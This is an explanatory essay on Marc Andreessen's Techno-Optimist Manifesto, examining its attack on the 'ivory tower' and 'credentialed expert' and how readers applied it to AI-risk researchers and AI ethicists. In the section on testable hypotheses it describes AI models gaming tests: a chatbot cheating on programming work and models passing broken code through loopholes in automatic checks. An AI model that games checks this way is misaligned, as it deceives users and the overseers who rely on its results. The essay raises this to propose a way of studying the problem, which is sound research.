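# Marc Andreessen's attack on the "ivory tower" and the "credentialed expert"

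## What the manifesto says about experts

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* is an essay of about 5,200 words that the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted on his firm's website on 16 October 2023. It defends technology, markets and economic growth, and includes a list of enemies near the end. One of them is "the ivory tower", which Andreessen couples with the worldview of the "credentialed expert". Some readers took this as an attack on people who study the dangers of artificial intelligence.

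Andreessen became known as a student at the University of Illinois, where he and Eric Bina wrote Mosaic, the web browser that first brought large numbers of people online. He later co-founded Netscape, and in 2009 he and Ben Horowitz started Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that buys stakes in young technology companies. He also sits on the board of Meta. The firm invests in software, cryptocurrency, biotechnology, defence and, increasingly, AI, including the model developers Mistral AI and Thinking Machines Lab. Andreessen therefore has a large financial stake in how fast AI develops and in who gets to slow it down. In January 2026, *Why Are We Here?* (Horowitz, 2026) announced more than $15 billion in new funds and named AI and crypto as the "key architectures of the future". The firm raised another $1.1 billion for chips, data-centre equipment and robots in August (Deutscher,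 2026, *Andreessen Horowitz raises $1.1B AI infrastructure fund for chips, robots and more*). Its announcement of that fund cited earlier investments in SpaceX, the weapons maker Anduril and the driverless-car company Waymo.

In the manifesto, Andreessen writes that everything good is "downstream of growth", which can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because populations are shrinking and resources are limited, he argues, only technology can sustain growth, and free markets are the best way to produce it. He considers AI the most powerful technology, a "universal problem solver" that could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented, had it existed, "a form of murder". This last step is weak because he counts the deaths that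 delay might cause but leaves out any that haste might cause. Meyer (2023) raised that objection in Fortune the day after the manifesto appeared, in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*.

Readers later identified Andreessen's "expert" with two groups, AI-risk researchers and AI ethicists. AI-risk researchers study how advanced AI could cause catastrophe, including loss of human control, and how to prevent it. Much of this research is on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. AI ethicists study harms such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation, mostly in systems already in use. Typical subjects are camera software that works worse on minorities and image generators that people use to make pornography of others without their consent.

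AI ethicists and AI-risk researchers often disagree. Some ethicists think talk of human extinction distracts from the people AI is hurting now, while many AI-risk researchers think the largest dangers lie in systems that nobody has built yet. Press coverage could easily treat them as one group. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) described a debate that often splits between people who want AI development paused or significantly restricted and optimists who oppose limits on innovation. That division puts an ethicist who wants audits of hiring software on the same side as a researcher who wants to halt the training of larger models.

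### The ivory-tower sentence

"The Enemy" is the thirteenth of the manifesto's fifteen parts. It centers on a run of twelve statements that begin "Our enemy is". The first enemy is stagnation and the last is Friedrich Nietzsche's "Last Man", a figure of comfortable, incurious humanity. Most are abstractions such as statism, bureaucracy and monopoly. The sixth is a type of institution that Andreessen describes as once "truth-seeking" but now in decay and "frantically trying to justify their ongoing funding". The description seems to fit universities, though the essay never uses the word "university".

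The seventh enemy the manifesto lists is "the ivory tower, the know-it-all credentialed expert worldview". Andreessen accuses it of "indulging in abstract theories, luxury beliefs, social engineering" and calls it "disconnected from the real world, delusional, unelected, and unaccountable". He also accuses it of "playing God with everyone else's lives, with total insulation from the consequences".

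The sentence packs in at least six separate charges:

1. Abstract theory: experts reason from models when they ought to reason from experience.
2. Luxury beliefs: experts hold opinions that bring status to well-off people while the costs fall on poorer people.
3. Social engineering: experts want to redesign how others live.
4. Detachment: experts have lost touch with the real world, to the point of delusion.
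5. Lack of election and accountability: nobody voted for the experts, and nobody can call them to account.
6. Insulation from consequences: when experts get something wrong, other people pay.

The manifesto's complaints about experts don't all apply to the same kind of person. Abstract theory, luxury beliefs and detachment are complaints about how someone thinks, and they could be true of a professor with no influence. Social engineering and insulation from consequences require power, and being unelected hardly matters without it. Anyone who applies all of these complaints to a particular group therefore has to show both that the group thinks badly and that it has some power over other people's lives.

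Andreessen gives no example of an ivory tower or a credentialed expert in the sentence that mentions them. His closest example comes three entries later, where he attacks the Precautionary Principle, the idea that society should hold back a technology whose dangers it does not yet understand. He blames that principle for blocking civilian nuclear power, a decision he calls "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". Here he points to a specific decision and its harm, but he doesn't say which experts were responsible.

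Andreessen's sentence about the "ivory tower" is forty words long, so writers may want to shorten it, but cuts change its meaning. If a quotation stops at "credentialed expert", the enemy seems to be a person, when the next word, "worldview", makes it an outlook. If it stops at "unaccountable", it loses the clause about consequences, which amounts to an argument about incentives, and what remains is mostly a sneer at professors. Meyer quoted the whole sentence and remarked that it should amuse anyone who had watched Silicon Valley over the past couple of decades.

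Still, the grammar gives readers some grounds for thinking that Andreessen meant people. A worldview can be abstract or delusional, but it can't stand for election or play God with anybody's life. The descriptions at the end of the sentence fit only the people who hold the worldview, even though Andreessen never changes the subject.

### Bad ideas and "captured people"

Andreessen seems to have expected some readers to take his criticism of experts as an attack on people. Right after writing "We have enemies", he adds that they are "not bad people – but rather bad ideas". If we take him at his word, he is attacking a way of thinking, and his criticism no longer applies to anyone who gives it up.

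After his list of enemies, Andreessen turns to the people "captured by these zombie ideas" and promises to explain to them that their fears are unwarranted. He says they suffer from *ressentiment*, Nietzsche's term for a grievance that becomes a moral code. He describes it as "a witches' brew of resentment, bitterness, and rage" and wants to help them out of their "self-imposed labyrinth of pain". He then invites them to join him, assuring them that "the water is warm".

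Andreessen treats his opponents less as enemies than as people to be cured or converted. This is friendlier than calling them wicked, but it is still a claim about the people rather than their arguments. In one respect it is more dismissive than open hostility, because an enemy might have an argument that needs an answer. Andreessen attributes his opponents' values to bitterness without giving evidence, and his account leaves out researchers who worry about AI because of an experiment or a mathematical result.

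Other passages also criticize people. The manifesto opens with "We are being lied to", which implies that someone is lying, although Andreessen doesn't say who. The eleventh enemy on his list is "deceleration, de-growth, depopulation", which he calls a nihilistic wish "so trendy among our elites". He maintains the distinction between ideas and people to the extent that he accuses no living individual, but he does question people's motives.

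### The "demoralization campaign"

The terms that belong most clearly to AI safety and AI ethics are not in the ivory-tower sentence at all. They come earlier, just after the line about bad ideas, where Andreessen describes a "mass demoralization campaign" that has gone on for six decades "against technology and against life". He lists twelve names for it. Eight come from environmental policy and corporate governance:

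- "sustainability"
- "de-growth"
- "the limits of growth"
- the United Nations' "Sustainable Development Goals"
- "stakeholder capitalism"
- "social responsibility"
- "ESG", the environmental, social and governance standards that some investors apply to companies
- the "Precautionary Principle"

A ninth, "risk management", is an ordinary banking term. The other three are "existential risk", the possibility of human extinction or permanent ruin, which is the central concern of many AI-risk researchers; "tech ethics", the wider field that includes AI ethics; and "trust and safety", online companies' work to limit abuse and harmful content on their services.

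These are names of fields and concepts. Andreessen names no AI researcher or AI ethicist as an enemy anywhere in the essay. The only thinkers whose own ideas he puts on the enemies list are Thomas More, who died in 1535, and the philosopher Alexandre Kojève, who died in 1968.

Some early coverage made clear that the enemies Andreessen listed were ideas, not people. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* quoted the "not bad people" line and all twelve terms. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* described "a literal enemies list of 'bad ideas'", and Meyer wrote of "enemy" concepts. Other coverage included people among the enemies. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that Andreessen had singled out "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" *teams*. He had not mentioned teams, and adding the word changes the target from two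 concepts to several thousand employees. The AI entrepreneur and critic Gary Marcus went further in a post quoted by Fortune (2023), objecting to "casting those who recognize those risks as the enemy". That is a defensible inference from the passage on captured people, but it is wrong as a report of what Andreessen wrote.

Careful outlets also changed his wording. In its headline, 404 Media wrote that Andreessen called AI *regulation* a form of murder, but his word was "deceleration". He may well think that regulation decelerates AI, but the headline, unlike his sentence, also covers safety rules that wouldn't slow developers down.

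The writer at Axios also proposed a milder reading of the twelve terms, in which Andreessen put them in quotation marks perhaps to signal that they are fine concepts which governments and companies have taken too far. The writer pointed out that he can hardly object to all of them in practice, since a16z has a written code of ethics and Meta, on whose board he sits, employs a large trust-and-safety workforce. The text gives this reading little support. Andreessen introduces the terms as "names", which commonly take quotation marks. He also repeats two of them later as enemies, without the marks. These are de-growth and the Precautionary Principle, which he calls "deeply immoral". The three terms closest to AI do not reappear, so the milder reading remains possible for them.

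Some readers also had an earlier Andreessen essay in mind, "Why AI Will Save the World", published on 6 June 2023, which attacked AI "doomers" directly. Fortune's *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen* (2023) called that essay a manifesto too in its headline, so a 2023 reference to "Andreessen's manifesto" can mean either text.

### Expertise elsewhere in the manifesto

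Andreessen returns to experts in a part headed "Technological Values", where he declares his belief in "the actual Scientific Method" and in "challenging the authority of experts". He also quotes the physicist Richard Feynman: "Science is the belief in the ignorance of experts." Feynman, who taught at the California Institute of Technology for most of his career, meant that a scientific claim has to survive testing, whoever makes it. That standard applies to venture capitalists as much as to professors, and it is not a reason to prefer an untested opinion to an expert's.

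A few lines later, Andreessen repeats the phrase "playing God" from the ivory-tower sentence and sets it against what he favors. He believes in "local knowledge, the people with actual information making decisions, not in playing God". This is probably the best clue to what he means by an expert. He is contrasting people close to a problem with people who decide for them from a distance, an idea he takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. He is not attacking knowledge itself, since the same list of values includes "radical competence" and he recommends technical education elsewhere in the essay.

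Andreessen's harshest remark about expertise is to list it alongside communism. Borrowing a contrast from the economist Thomas Sowell, he rejects "the Unconstrained Vision of Utopia, Communism, and Expertise". The capital letter and the other items in the list suggest that he means expertise as a basis for running a society, as communism is. He doesn't say so, and a reader who saw only this phrase could think he was putting experts themselves in the same class as communist dictators.

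Andreessen also relies on experts to support his arguments. He says the Yale economist William Nordhaus "has shown" that the creators of a new technology keep only about 2% of its value, and he closes the point with "QED". On nuclear power, he quotes Thomas Murray, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1953, and adds that Murray "was right too". Murray was appointed to his post, so being unelected can't be disqualifying by itself, at least for an official who supports building reactors. Axios reported that Andreessen was also due to attend an AI "expert forum" that Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was holding eight days after the manifesto appeared.

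The essay ends with a list of 56 "Patron Saints of Techno-Optimism", whose work Andreessen recommends "in lieu of detailed endnotes and citations". The first three are pseudonymous or project accounts on Twitter, including @BasedBeffJezos, a leading voice of effective accelerationism, the movement to speed up technology and above all AI. The list also includes John Galt, a character in an Ayn Rand novel. But about half of the 56 held university posts at some point, and seven won Nobel prizes: Feynman, Hayek, Nordhaus, Milton Friedman, Joel Mokyr, Paul Romer and Bertrand Russell. Andreessen can consistently admire these people and object to government by professors, as several of them did, but the list is harder to reconcile with contempt for credentials or for worrying about extinction. In 1955 Russell issued a public appeal, which Albert Einstein also signed, warning that a war with hydrogen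 bombs might end the human race.

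## How the charge was applied to AI-risk researchers and AI ethicists

In June 2023, four months before he wrote the ivory-tower sentence, Andreessen said in "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay on a16z's website, that the "AI safety expert", the "AI ethicist" and the "AI risk researcher" are "paid to be doomers". None of those titles appears in the manifesto, but readers who took its "credentialed expert" to mean people who study the dangers of AI could base that reading on the essay. Meyer, writing in Fortune, treated the manifesto as the essay's sequel.

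In the June essay, Andreessen argues that fear of AI is a moral panic, like earlier panics over electric lighting and the car. He considers five dangers: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, worsen inequality, or help bad people do bad things. He rejects the first four and accepts the fifth, then adds that the greatest risk is China winning the AI race. His attack on experts falls under the first two dangers, where he discusses AI-risk researchers and then the concerns of AI ethicists.

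### The argument from pay

Andreessen starts from "Baptists and bootleggers", a label the economist Bruce Yandle coined in 1983 for two groups that often want the same rule. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it wicked, and bootleggers wanted the ban because they sold alcohol illegally. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are true believers in AI doom, while the bootleggers hope to profit from regulation that keeps out competitors. He cites as a precedent the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to tame banks that were "too big to fail", and says the same banks are now much larger.

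Andreessen then writes that a cynic would also suspect the people whom "universities, think tanks, activist groups, and media outlets" pay to attack AI of being bootleggers. Anyone with a salary or grant "to foster AI panic" is "probably a Bootlegger". Universities head that list, so this is about as close as the essay comes to attacking an ivory tower. But the label fits these people less well, because a bootlegger profits from the ban itself. A researcher on a grant profits from worry about AI, and might well lose the grant if a ban ended that worry.

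The theory also cannot show that the Baptists are wrong. Andreessen admits that bootleggers exploit Baptists "even when the Baptists are right", and that it isn't enough to "impugn their motives". A few paragraphs later he impugns them anyway, saying their position is too unscientific and extreme for the usual courtesy. He offers three explanations for it: some AI developers exaggerate the danger of their work to advertise its importance, some experts are paid to worry, and "AI risk" has become a cult.

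The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed Andreessen earlier that year, replied that the June essay questioned people's motives when it should have answered their arguments. Andreessen later blocked Patel on Twitter. Some retellings mistakenly tie their dispute to the manifesto. An investor in AI start-ups made the same complaint about the essay in Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, calling it "riddled with ad hominem arguments". That critic had much the same financial interests as Andreessen but came to a different view, which suggests that people's opinions can't simply be inferred from their financial interests.

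If a financial interest were enough to dismiss someone's argument, Andreessen's could be dismissed too. He ends the June essay by saying that he and his firm, a16z, are "thrilled to back" the engineers building AI. A safety researcher's salary is small compared with the returns a16z could make if AI companies grow without restrictions. Timnit Gebru, an AI ethicist and no ally of Andreessen's, also bases an argument on money. She said on a podcast from DAIR, the research institute she founded, that effective altruists' money seemed to be "driving the field of AI". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with its donations, and it has funded much AI-risk research.

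So everyone in this dispute can point to someone who is being paid. Pay is a good reason to check a claim and to ask which questions go unfunded, but it doesn't show whether the claim is true.

### The comparison with a cult

Andreessen's third explanation is that "AI risk" has become one of California's many cults. He quotes a definition of millenarianism, the belief that a coming upheaval will transform society, and inserts AI terms in brackets. In his version, the upheaval is the arrival of AI, and the dramatic events that might prevent it are bans and airstrikes on data centers. He also mentions that the movement's donors included Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder whom US prosecutors had by then charged with fraud.

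The cult comparison in Andreessen's brackets proves very little about whether AI is dangerous, because a group can behave like a sect and still be right about the thing it fears. The same exercise would also make the campaign against nuclear weapons a cult, since its members feared a catastrophe and proposed drastic measures to prevent it. It would nearly fit Andreessen himself, who opens the June essay by announcing that he brings "the good news" and later says that if AI replaced all human labor the result would be "a material utopia".

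Andreessen calls the idea that AI might decide to kill people a "category error", because AI is "math – code – computers", which people build, own and control. He says it has no goals because it isn't alive, and that it won't come alive "any more than your toaster will".

Patel answered that the builders of the Chernobyl power station did not want a meltdown. People can lose control of something they built and own. Point Nine said the line about AI not being alive packed unusually many questionable assumptions into one short sentence. The weak assumption is that only living things can pursue a goal. A chess program is not alive, but it will take an opponent's queen when that helps it win, and most AI-risk researchers need "goal" to mean no more than that.

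### Alignment and the "partisan social engineers"

Under the second danger, Andreessen criticizes people who worry about what AI says. He calls them "a small and isolated coterie of partisan social engineers" and warns readers not to let "the thought police suppress AI". He accepts that any service will restrict some content, such as child pornography and incitement to violence. But he argues from the history of social media that once a system for restricting content exists, governments and activists demand that it cover more and more. He thinks the same pressure would matter far more for AI, because he expects AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world".

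Andreessen applies this argument to the word "alignment". In the June essay, he says that people who feared AI would kill everyone called their field "AI safety", and that people worried about social harms such as hate speech and misinformation use the newer term "AI alignment". Patel objected that Andreessen had confused misalignment with content moderation.

Moderation can succeed while alignment fails. For example, a chatbot might never insult anyone but cheat on its programming work because cheating earned high scores in training. Another chatbot might write racist abuse because its user asked for it and its developer wanted it to obey. That chatbot may be doing just what both of them intend, but an AI ethicist would still object. Andreessen also has the history wrong, because AI-risk researchers had used "alignment" for their own problem for years before chatbots became popular.

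The mistake is understandable because developers often use the same technique for both jobs. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more common. The ratings can reward following instructions, refusing to help build a bomb, or avoiding a political opinion, and companies have called all of this alignment. Andreessen's question "Whose human values?" is a fair one to ask these companies, and AI ethicists ask it too. When Gebru discussed the manifesto for DAIR, she said people wanted to control their own future and not hand it over to billionaires.

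### Gebru and Hanna on a "family" quarrel

Gebru discussed the manifesto with Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, in an episode of their podcast recorded on 1 April 2024. They opened with an April Fool's joke that they were now "all in on AI safety". When they reached the manifesto's enemies, Hanna objected that Andreessen had put existential risk, ESG and tech ethics "all in the same breath". Many AI ethicists regard talk of extinction as hype that helps the companies selling AI, so they had reason to object to being grouped with people who worry about it.

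Gebru said that Andreessen was "not even addressing" AI ethicists. She compared the manifesto to "infighting" in a family she didn't want to be close to. The family is what she and the philosopher Émile Torres call the TESCREAL bundle, an acronym for seven overlapping movements that include transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru argues that these movements share a belief in limitless expansion and a near-divine machine, and that their members "cycle between utopia and apocalypse". In her account, Andreessen is in the utopian phase and AI-risk researchers are in the apocalyptic one.

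Her reading explains some features of the manifesto. Andreessen calls AI a "universal problem solver", which is closer to an AI-risk researcher's estimate of its power than to Gebru's. Hanna also thought it natural that Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the best-known writers on AI catastrophe, are missing from his list of patron saints, since he is attacking them. But her reading doesn't fit the June essay, where Andreessen names the "AI ethicist", spends many paragraphs on hate speech, misinformation and "algorithmic bias", and tells ethicists that most of the world does not want them to win.

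### Two technologists who did not accept the division

Gary Marcus and Vitalik Buterin answered the manifesto, and neither opposes technology. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had founded an AI company and sold it to Uber, objected that Andreessen had made enemies of people who recognize AI's risks. The manifesto does not allow for someone who likes the technology and thinks the risks are real.

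Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, the network behind the second-largest cryptocurrency, is such a person. In his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he agrees with Andreessen that technology has brought enormous benefits and that delaying it usually does a lot of harm. He makes an exception for AI, because an AI more intelligent than people could replace them as the dominant species. He put the chance of AI killing everyone at around 10%. He wants society to speed up technologies that favor defense, such as better protection against viruses and hackers, and to take more care with superintelligent AI. He calls this approach "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential.

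Buterin has a stake in the debate because he had given cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. But as a funder of this work, he can hardly be motivated by a salary from it. His essay also makes the manifesto's choice between acceleration and deceleration look too simple, since he wants to accelerate some technologies partly because he fears AI.

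### What Andreessen said after the manifesto

Andreessen discussed the manifesto in at least two long interviews in late 2023, and in both he aimed parts of the ivory-tower charge at other people. He told Pethokoukis, in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, that his critique was of "our elite culture, not our mass culture". The elites he described set policy, decide what appears in the media and can get people fired. His example was SpaceX's Starship rocket, which he said "elite bureaucrats" were keeping on the ground for the sake of a bird. He complained that "there was no vote" on that trade-off, applying the manifesto's "unelected" charge to environmental regulators.

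When Pethokoukis asked about people in the industry who warn of existential risk, Andreessen went back to the analogy of Baptists and bootleggers. The Baptists, he said, "tend to be writers and science-fiction-oriented people". The bootleggers were "a small set of big companies and CEOs" seeking rules that only they could afford to follow, and he thought the British government's AI Safety Summit was an example of this. He did not mention salaried researchers or ethicists in that answer, and the writers he did mention are nearly the opposite of credentialed experts.

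The other interview was a conversation with his business partner, Ben Horowitz, which a16z reposted in January 2026 (Horowitz and Andreessen (2026), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*). According to the transcript in StationLM's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2026), Andreessen cited an article on the technology site TechCrunch near the start as a "great example of a luxury belief". The article had asked when he last spoke to a poor person. Horowitz said its writers had gone to expensive schools, while Andreessen grew up without money in a small Wisconsin town.

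StationLM's summary of the conversation also includes the argument that inventors are poor judges of how people will use their inventions and so deserve no special authority over policy. That argument would apply to AI scientists who warn about AI, but also to Andreessen, who co-wrote Mosaic and now gives advice on policy.

The link between the October sentence and people who study AI's dangers is therefore an inference by readers. They had decent grounds for it, since "social engineering" in October echoes "social engineers" in June, and the manifesto's list of demoralizing terms includes both "existential risk" and "tech ethics". A reader may reasonably conclude that Andreessen had these professions in mind, among others, though he did not say so.

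### Who is in the ivory tower?

The "ivory tower" label is hard to apply to Geoffrey Hinton. He was a professor at the University of Toronto and won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, but he also spent a decade at Google, where his ideas went into products that billions of people use. In May 2023 he left so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. "Paid to be a doomer" gets his case backwards, because he gave up a job to give these warnings. In the June essay Andreessen concedes that some of the believers are "actual innovators of the technology" and suggests that people in that position are boasting, which is a different charge from being out of touch with the real world.

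The "ivory tower" charge doesn't fit Gebru either. She was co-leading Google's Ethical AI team when she lost her job in December 2020. DAIR says Google fired her for raising issues of discrimination at work, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Either way, she had worked inside one of the companies she was criticizing, and speaking out had consequences for her. Yudkowsky, whom Gebru mocks for writing about bombing data centers, is probably the model for Andreessen's remark about airstrikes. He comes closest to the "doomer" of the June essay, but he isn't "credentialed", since he never went to high school or college.

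The "ivory tower" label suits some people. On 30 May 2023, a week before Andreessen's essay, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", comparing the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did many professors who didn't run companies, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. A critic could call these professors an ivory tower, but would still have to show that they were wrong.

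But Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it too. They are "unelected", but they run the laboratories that build the most powerful models, so they are not "disconnected from the real world". Andreessen makes a better argument against people like them in the June essay when he says to "watch their actions, not their words", since a person who thought a machine might exterminate humanity would presumably stop building it. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk*, which draws on interviews or correspondence with three dozen people about the debate, calls it "a pretty crazy situation" that companies were spending fortunes on a technology they admitted could wipe out humanity. The usual defense, which may be sincere but is also very convenient for the companies, is that a rival would build the technology anyway, and less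 carefully.

Andreessen's bootlegger theory fits the heads of AI laboratories better than his ivory-tower sentence does. Expensive safety rules could protect today's leading companies from newcomers, which gives some reason to suspect their motives. But the theory can't explain why professors with no company to protect signed alongside them.

### The demand for a testable hypothesis

Andreessen's best challenge to AI-risk researchers in the June essay doesn't depend on anyone's motives. He asks them, "What is the testable hypothesis?" He also asks what would falsify it and how anyone would know that a "danger zone" was near. He says the usual answer is "You can't prove it won't happen!" He is right that the full claim can't be tested, because nobody can run an experiment on human extinction. But researchers can test some parts of it.

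AI-risk researchers worry about reinforcement learning, a method in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. They worry that a model trained this way will learn to aim for high scores instead of serving the people it works for. This is hard to detect because in ordinary tasks, the work that scores well is also the work the user wants. If a user asks for a program, for example, a model that aims only for a high score will write one that works, just as a model that aims to be helpful would.

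Suppose a user plainly asks for a working program, but a broken one could pass the task's automatic checks. A model that aims only for a high score will use this loophole if that is easier, while a model that aims to be helpful will not. Researchers could give the same task to versions of a model from successive stages of training. If reinforcement learning teaches models to please graders, later versions should cheat more often than earlier ones. If they didn't, that would count against the hypothesis.

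A prediction like that meets Andreessen's first two demands for this one part of the claim, because a particular result would count against it. One can make the prediction without supposing that the model is alive.

Such a test would leave a lot unanswered. Later versions of a model are usually more skilled and might cheat more only because they notice more loopholes, so researchers would have to check how often each version spots one. Cheating on a programming task is also very different from escaping human control. On Andreessen's third question, a rising rate of cheating would suggest that models were moving toward the danger zone, but it wouldn't show where that zone begins.

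## The case against unaccountable experts, and its reversal onto Andreessen

Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis is about whether AI-risk researchers are right, but his ivory-tower sentence is about whether experts should have power over other people's lives at all. He gives no argument there, but he borrows most of his charges against experts from the economists Friedrich Hayek and Thomas Sowell and the essayist Rob Henderson, who did argue for them.

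### Where the argument comes from

Hayek gave the best-known account of his knowledge problem in the 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society". He asks the reader to imagine that a source of tin has dried up. The price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin, though hardly any of them know why it is scarce. A planner who wanted the same result would have to know which factories could switch to another metal, and at what cost. Much of that knowledge is in the heads of people who have never written it down, and it goes out of date quickly, so even a brilliant and well-meaning planner fails.

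Andreessen shortens this to the claim that "all actual information is on the edges" and that the center "knows nothing". Hayek was more careful, allowing in the same essay that well-chosen experts may be the best people to command *scientific* knowledge, though somebody still has to choose them. That concession matters a lot for AI, because a shopkeeper knows better than any official whether the shop needs a chatbot but has no special knowledge of whether a training method produces models that deceive their developers. Prices don't help much here either, because they reflect what buyers and sellers care about. A danger to third parties affects the price only if something like a law or an insurer makes the seller pay for it.

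Sowell's *A Conflict of Visions* (1987) contrasts the constrained vision, which takes people as flawed and trusts practices that have survived trial, with the unconstrained vision, which trusts reason to remake society. The unconstrained vision gives people a reason to put the best reasoners in charge, which is probably why Andreessen lists "Expertise" beside "Utopia". Sowell's *Intellectuals and Society* (2009) adds an argument about incentives, that intellectuals rarely suffer for being wrong. An engineer whose bridge falls down is ruined, but an intellectual produces only ideas, which other intellectuals judge. One of Sowell's examples is the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famine on that scale never came, but Ehrlich kept winning prizes. Another is Bertrand Russell, one of Andreessen's patron saints, who wanted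 Britain to disarm in the 1930s.

Henderson, who grew up in foster homes and served in the Air Force before going to Yale, popularized the term "luxury beliefs" in 2019. He argued that expensive goods no longer set the rich apart as they once did, so the rich now use opinions to show their status. A Yale classmate told him that monogamy was outdated, although she came from a stable, affluent family and intended to marry. He thought she could hold this opinion without harm to herself because she wasn't going to live by it, while poorer children would suffer if marriage declined.

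Together, these points make a serious argument. Experts who direct other people's lives lack local knowledge, suffer little when they are wrong, and may gain status from a harmful opinion, so their mistakes could last for decades even if no one is stupid or wicked.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the manifesto's example, and Andreessen explained the reasoning more fully to Pethokoukis. He started from the French economist Frédéric Bastiat's distinction between the seen and the unseen. People notice a reactor accident but not the deaths that an unbuilt reactor would have prevented. A regulator will face an inquiry for approving a bad design but probably no consequences for rejecting a good one. The precautionary principle makes this bias worse, because in Andreessen's account it forbids any technology that nobody has proved harmless, even while people breathe smoke from other fuels. He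 concluded that the same mentality was now holding back AI, and that the deaths it caused would be just as real.

The premise about harm is strong. Our World in Data estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, and that nuclear power causes about 0.03, including the deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. If regulation kept coal plants running in place of reactors, it caused deaths.

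Andreessen's history is weaker. He told Pethokoukis that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved no new plant for 40 years. The commission approved no new construction between 1978 and 2012, but American utilities had also stopped ordering reactors, and they eventually cancelled every one they had ordered from 1974 to 1978. Rules that raised costs were one reason, along with high interest rates and slower growth in demand for electricity. Andreessen also cited the millions who die each year from burning wood and other biomass at home, but most of them live in poor countries, where an American regulator had little to do with the lack of electricity. Historians usually trace the precautionary principle to West German environmental policy, especially on clean air, so it is doubtful that anyone "invented" it to stop nuclear power.

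Techdirt's *New Year's Message* (2023), which shares Andreessen's enthusiasm for innovation, used the nuclear example against him. It blamed the excessive caution on careless early deployment, which led to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and argued that more care at the start would have meant more nuclear power later. This plausibly explains why the caution lasted, but it can't explain how it began, because the accidents happened in 1979 and 1986, after orders had collapsed. A commenter under the post made much the same objection.

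Ezra Klein, in a New York Times column excerpted in New Savanna's *Ezra Klein on Andreesen's Reactionary Futurism* (2023), agreed that nuclear regulation had been too heavy-handed. But he pointed out that the industry had run into similar trouble in countries with very different rules, and that Andreessen ignored the advances in solar, wind and batteries that public policy had helped bring about. Elysian's *Yes, I am a techno-optimist* argued that even if the rules are too strict, some regulation is needed to stop plants from dumping their waste. It also cited the economics writer Noah Smith, who noted that the nuclear age began with a government program, the Manhattan Project.

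France is an awkward case for both sides. In 1974 its government began a huge reactor program that engineers at the state electricity company had largely designed and parliament barely debated. Nuclear power now supplies about two-thirds of the country's electricity. So a rich country could choose to refuse precaution, as Andreessen says, but the people who made that choice were credentialed, unelected central planners.

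The example does establish that caution can kill. Applying it to AI requires a further argument, because AI-risk researchers fear an accident that nobody would survive to learn from, whereas an industry can learn from a reactor accident and carry on.

### The defenders

Pethokoukis, an economic policy writer whose own pro-technology book had just come out, said he had yet to find "a sentence or even a word" in the manifesto that he disagreed with. In *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics*, published in Faster, Please!, he blamed its poor reception on journalists steeped in "silly tales of 'late capitalism'". That is a fair complaint about some reviews. Andreessen's claim that productivity growth raises wages over the long run is close to textbook economics, and critics who called it libertarian fantasy were wrong.

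The Free Market Futurist agreed with Andreessen "at nearly every point", including on nuclear power, though he thought the essay was far too long. He warned that anyone who dismissed it as an out-of-touch billionaire's vanity project would miss the growing school of thought behind it.

Nate Silver, the election forecaster, agreed with most of the manifesto, including much of its case against overcautious elites, but not with its view of AI risk. In September 2024 he told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that it would be selfish of wealthy Westerners to stop AI for decades, since most of the world is still far from a Norwegian standard of living. He was more open to shorter pauses, and he took the danger of extinction seriously.

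Pethokoukis also raised with Andreessen the objection that he himself holds the unconstrained vision. Andreessen replied that he believed in "slouching towards utopia", a phrase from the economist Brad DeLong, and that technologists and their inventions are "deeply flawed" like everyone else. This answer fits Sowell's constrained vision, which Andreessen endorses in the manifesto, using the same phrase. But he also writes there that more technology can solve every material problem and that society should drive intelligence and energy "to infinity". Sowell's constrained vision is about trade-offs, so someone who held it might well be wary of a technology whose side effects nobody can foresee.

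### "Unelected and unaccountable", applied to a billionaire

Critics most often reply that the ivory-tower sentence describes Andreessen himself. Meyer hinted at this by calling the sentence amusing. Klein said in an aside that playing God with other people's lives "arguably describes the kinds of technologists Andreessen is calling forth". Robert Wright, a journalist who calls himself "pretty pro-technology", made the argument at greater length in *Marc Andreessen's Mindless Techno-optimism* (2024). He complained of abstract theorizing from "an unelected and unaccountable billionaire" who is insulated from the consequences of his ideas, and called Andreessen's attack on experts "faux populism".

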